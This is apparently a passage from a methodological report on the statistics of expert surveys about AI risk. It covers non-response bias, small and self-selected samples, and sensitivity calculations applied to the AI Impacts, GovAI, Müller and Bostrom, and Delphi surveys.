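Repeating the same vignettes every year could also show whether Cisco's index has stayed flat because leaders' standards rose. If standards had risen, leaders would rate the same hypothetical company lower each year. But this test works only if the company's description means the same thing to leaders each year. Taking four hours to switch off an AI system may have seemed quick when the system only drafted letters, but dangerously slow once it could make payments.

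The main drawback of vignettes is the time they take. Respondents need about 15 seconds to read a 60-word case silently and perhaps another 10 to choose a rating, so three cases would add a little over a minute. Three cases for each of three aspects of readiness would add nearly four minutes, about a third of the 11 minutes that the median respondent spent on the GovAI survey. An interviewer would need about five minutes to read the nine cases aloud. Giving each respondent only one of the three cases for each aspect would cut the added time by two-thirds, but the analysis would then need the statistical model and the large sample it requires.

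## How much can a small or self-selected sample of experts show?

A small or self-selected sample can show that some experts hold a view, and sometimes that most of the people invited do, but it rarely shows how common the view is in the whole field. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 47% of respondents to the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to reply, the share among everyone invited would be about 31%.

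### None out of sixteen

Chance error is the easiest part to calculate. After its follow-up questions, Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff thought its model would probably be able to replace a junior researcher. Suppose that a share *p* of the company's technical staff did think so. If the company had picked 16 people at random from a large staff, the chance of missing everyone with that view would be:

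(1 − p)^16

If about 21% of employees held the view, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 2.5% of the time. The two-sided 95% interval for the share who hold it therefore runs from 0% to 21%. If one employee in ten held the view, a random 16 would miss all of them 19% of the time. Counting the participant who never directly answered the follow-up as a "yes" raises the top of the interval to 30%.

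Anthropic, though, chose people to cover different kinds of work rather than at random, so no formula gives a margin of error. The strength of the result depends on whether the people chosen were more or less impressed by the model than their colleagues. If Anthropic had asked the 16 employees most impressed by the model and still found nobody above 50%, the result would be stronger than one from a random sample, but the same result from the 16 least impressed would be worth very little.

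### Fifty-one out of ninety-two

The usual formula for chance error assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the group. In the GovAI survey, 51 of the 92 invited experts replied, so only 41 opinions are missing. The finite population correction takes this into account by multiplying the standard error by:

√((92 − 51) / (92 − 1)) = 0.67

For a statement that half the respondents support, the 95% margin shrinks from about 14 points to about 9.

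The correction treats the 41 experts who didn't respond as missing at random. Some may have been busy, but others may have found the statements naive or objected to the whole idea of AGI. If experts' opinions affected whether they responded, the smaller margin of error overstates the survey's precision.

The response rate is high enough that, for the most popular statements, we don't need to assume anything about the experts who didn't respond. If all 51 respondents rated a practice and 98% agreed with it, 50 people supported it. Even if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, those 50 would still be a majority (54%) of the 92 experts invited. This result doesn't extend to experts whom GovAI didn't invite.

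### Colleagues and friends of friends

Sixteen colleagues also provide less evidence about AI experts in general than sixteen strangers would. They read the same internal documents and hear the same arguments over lunch, and their employer hired them partly for their outlook. A standard approximation for the number of independent opinions is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of respondents, *m* is the number in each group of colleagues, and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that comes from differences between groups. If 50 experts come from ten organisations, five from each, and ρ is 0.3, they count as about 23 independent respondents. If ρ is 0.2, sixteen people from a single company count as four, and a thousand would count as fewer than five.

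These values of ρ are invented, since nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI experts. The discount also depends on the question. For a claim about Anthropic's own staff, the company's culture is part of what the survey is meant to measure, so the 16 respondents' shared culture is no reason to discount their answers.

Referral creates the same problem, but it is harder to detect. When experts nominate colleagues, they tend to name people they respect, who often agree with them. Unless the survey team records who referred whom, an analyst can't tell which respondents belong to the same group.

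### The 85% who didn't reply

In large surveys, non-response can do far more damage than chance. For any average or percentage:

bias = share who did not reply × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers with working email addresses replied. If 47% of those who replied would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 37% of those who didn't reply would, the survey's figure is 8.5 points too high. The margin of sampling error on that question, which 1,321 people answered, is less than 3 points. A low response rate increases the bias that such a difference causes, but if the decision to reply is unrelated to people's views, a 15% response rate doesn't bias the result.

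To weaken that link, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They also offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it gives researchers with no interest in the subject a reason to reply.

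The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these characteristics had no significant link with respondents' forecasts. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but there were too few of them to change the totals much. Suppose women made up 10% of respondents and 15% of non-respondents, and the share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe was 20 points lower among women than among men. Weighting them correctly would lower the overall 47% by less than a point. More replies from Asia might instead have raised the risk estimates, since AI Impacts notes that respondents who had studied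 there gave higher ones.

Two male academics in Europe can look identical in public records even if one is worried about AI risk and the other isn't. Comparing respondents with non-respondents on those records would therefore miss the selection critics care about most, in which worry about AI risk affects who responds.

AI Impacts has better evidence on that point. It looked separately at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it, so the 5% can't be due to committed worriers choosing to respond.

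### The critics' doubts

That argument doesn't cover sceptics who decline to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did. Others may have ignored the invitation because they recognised its source. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the survey series comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. Critics also compare the 15% response rate with the 60% or more that some leading medical journals expect of surveys.

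AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and its results would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of the team's competence, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, because other surveys with low rates may be biased too.

Its point about people dropping out is more convincing. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. If questions about extinction put sceptics off, more people should have quit when they reached those questions. Another 492 people saw at most three pages and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have given less than a 10% chance of catastrophe, including them would lower the 47% only to 40%.

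The evidence on name recognition is more mixed. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response. She acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. The 2016 survey, sent when AI Impacts was hardly known, had the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. However, the 2023 invitation named some of the team and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out what the survey would ask about.

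In 2024 the team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, out of tens of thousands invited. Two of them cited, among other reasons, the consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to "long-term" risks instead of "systemic problems". The 12 cared enough to explain their refusal, so they may not represent everyone who declined. Even if they were a random sample of that group, the 95% confidence interval for the share with this motive would run from 2% to 48%.

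We can't be sure which way self-selection biases the results. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those who thought they would were more positive about AI than those who thought they wouldn't, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.13 on the ATTARI-12 attitude scale. If AI researchers behaved the same way, a survey of them would understate their worry. But people who dislike AI have an obvious reason to avoid a panel that uses it, and that reason doesn't apply to an ordinary questionnaire about AI.

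### How strong would the selection have to be?

A sensitivity calculation avoids having to settle who stayed away. Let *p* be the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and suppose they are *R* times as likely to reply as the others. The share *s* among respondents is then:

s = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p)

Solving for the share among everyone invited:

p = s / (s + R(1 − s))

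With *s* at 47% and *R* at 2, *p* is 0.47 / (0.47 + 1.06), or 31%.

| How likely concerned researchers are to reply, compared with others | Share of all invited researchers |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 64% |
| Equally likely | 47% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 37% |
| Twice as likely | 31% |
| Three times as likely | 23% |

Response rates differed between demographic groups by factors of roughly 1.2 to 1.6. Opinions about catastrophe should have affected response less than working in industry did, because the invitation didn't mention risk and most recipients had probably given the subject little thought. It therefore seems pessimistic to assume that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, and a factor of three would be hard to explain. If the factor was no more than two, at least three in ten of the invited researchers would give catastrophe a 10% chance or more.

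The 5% median is more sensitive to who replies than this large minority is. All respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and 58% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest (0.58 / 0.42), the median for all invited researchers would fall below 5%. AI Impacts calls it highly implausible that people motivated by concern about AI risk produced the 5% median, and its result for those who had thought little about the subject supports this. But a mild reluctance to reply among sceptics of all kinds would be enough to move the median to 3% or 4%. That difference would matter little for policy.

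Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the share of everyone surveyed who would give at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from about 7% to 92%. The low figure assumes that none of the people who didn't reply would do so (0.15 × 47%), and the high figure assumes that all of them would (7% + 85%). Any narrower range depends on a belief about those people, so it helps to state that belief as a value of *R*.

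### Pressing the people who refused

The obvious remedy for self-selection is to ask the non-respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this after surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated, among other things, the chance that human-level AI would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
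|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The published average across all respondents was 18%. The two conference groups were much more pessimistic than the others, and they supplied about two-thirds of the replies despite making up little more than a third of the people invited. They also knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted the conferences. If we weight each group by the number of people invited, the average falls to about 12%. This corrects only for differences between the groups, and we still have to assume that the people who didn't reply agree with those in their group who did.

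Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, refused to take part, although he had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. He told the team, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. His refusal kept one very sceptical answer out of the results. The invitation may have encouraged such reactions, because it mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence and its subtitle, which includes the word "Dangers".

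Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI sooner than their group's mean and median. The third, from the conference, expected it sooner than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but noted that the sample was very small.

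A second weakness of the follow-up is that 25 of the 28 still did not respond. The three who answered after a personal request are probably the ones most like the original respondents, since someone with Dreyfus's views would have refused both times.

### Four per cent or eight?

AI Impacts gives a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the one from University College London. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey. Both London figures are correct, but the higher one includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the lower one includes only the responses analysed. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed 4,260 of these (about 4% of those invited).

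AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, so its 15% isn't directly comparable with the 4%. A fairer measure is completed questionnaires as a share of all invitations sent, which is 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for London, still a large gap.

The London team offered no payment. It drew its list from researchers who had posted papers in AI-related categories on a preprint server, including scientists who only apply AI to their own fields, and invited a random selection of them. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a purposive, convenience sample and assume some self-selection. In the survey, 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry, but because the analysis covers only 4% of the list, the share among everyone invited could in principle be almost anything. This is no reason to think the figure is wrong, but it means that having more respondents (4,260 against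 2,778) gives the survey no advantage over AI Impacts' survey on this point.

Good methods don't guarantee a high response rate. For their survey on subjective experience in AI, Dreksler and colleagues emailed authors from the same six venues AI Impacts used, kept the invitation neutral and paid the equivalent of $50. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part.

### Experts who nominate themselves

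Self-selection can skew a sample most when people know the subject in advance, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did.

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists, a sample somewhere between an audience and a random sample. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form where experts could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to the field. The team invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation through the other two channels and ignored it.

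According to the study, experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. Participants also selected themselves for each risk, since they rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. People who specialise in a danger may have chosen the specialty because it alarmed them.

This affects the study's most striking result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval covers chance error among experts of this kind, but not the possibility that less worried experts chose not to take part. The ranking of the risks may be biased in a similar way, since different people rated different risks. If cybersecurity specialists are more pessimistic by temperament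 than specialists in discrimination, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the two risks are equally severe.

The team could easily test both problems by comparing the experts it invited directly with those who nominated themselves, and by asking everyone to rate two or three of the same risks. All participants answered a question about top concerns, and their answers already provide a hint. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among those concerns but twentieth by severity when specialists rated it.

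### When a small group is better

A purposive sample consists of people chosen for what they know, which suits some questions well. If a survey needs to find out whether anybody has tested an agency's off switch, one technician who was present at a test can answer that better than a thousand civil servants with no knowledge of it. Purposive samples are also good for collecting objections, because an argument is just as strong if only one respondent thinks of it. But percentages from a purposive sample can't be applied to anyone outside it.

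A survey of a small group can provide reliable percentages when it covers everyone of interest and nearly all of them reply. Suppose that 20 officials decide how their government responds to AI failures. Eighteen answer a survey, and nine of them say they would shut down a failing system without waiting for the supplier. Whatever the other two would answer, the share of all 20 who would say this is between 45% and 55%. The table shows the same calculation for real surveys, assuming that half the respondents say "yes".

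| Survey | Share of invitees in the results | Possible share among all invited |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4% | 2% to 98% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 wave | 15% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 31% | 15.5% to 84.5% |
| GovAI | 55% | 28% to 72% |
| Twenty officials (invented) | 90% | 45% to 55% |

Selection bias can make a large survey little more accurate than a very small random sample. If concerned researchers were twice as likely as others to reply to the 2023 survey, its figure of 47% would be 16 points too high. A random sample of eight researchers, all of whom replied, would typically miss the true share by about the same amount, so the survey's other 1,300 answers would have added almost no accuracy on this question.

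The 20 officials' answers describe only themselves, though, and in so small a group colleagues can often guess who said what.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by running a large survey and then trying intensively to reach a few of the people who ignored it. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the effect of non-response. Suppose it picked 200 non-respondents at random and persuaded 60% of them to answer. Apart from chance error, those 120 extra replies would shrink the gap between the lowest and highest possible shares for the whole list from 85 points to 34 (0.85 × 40%).
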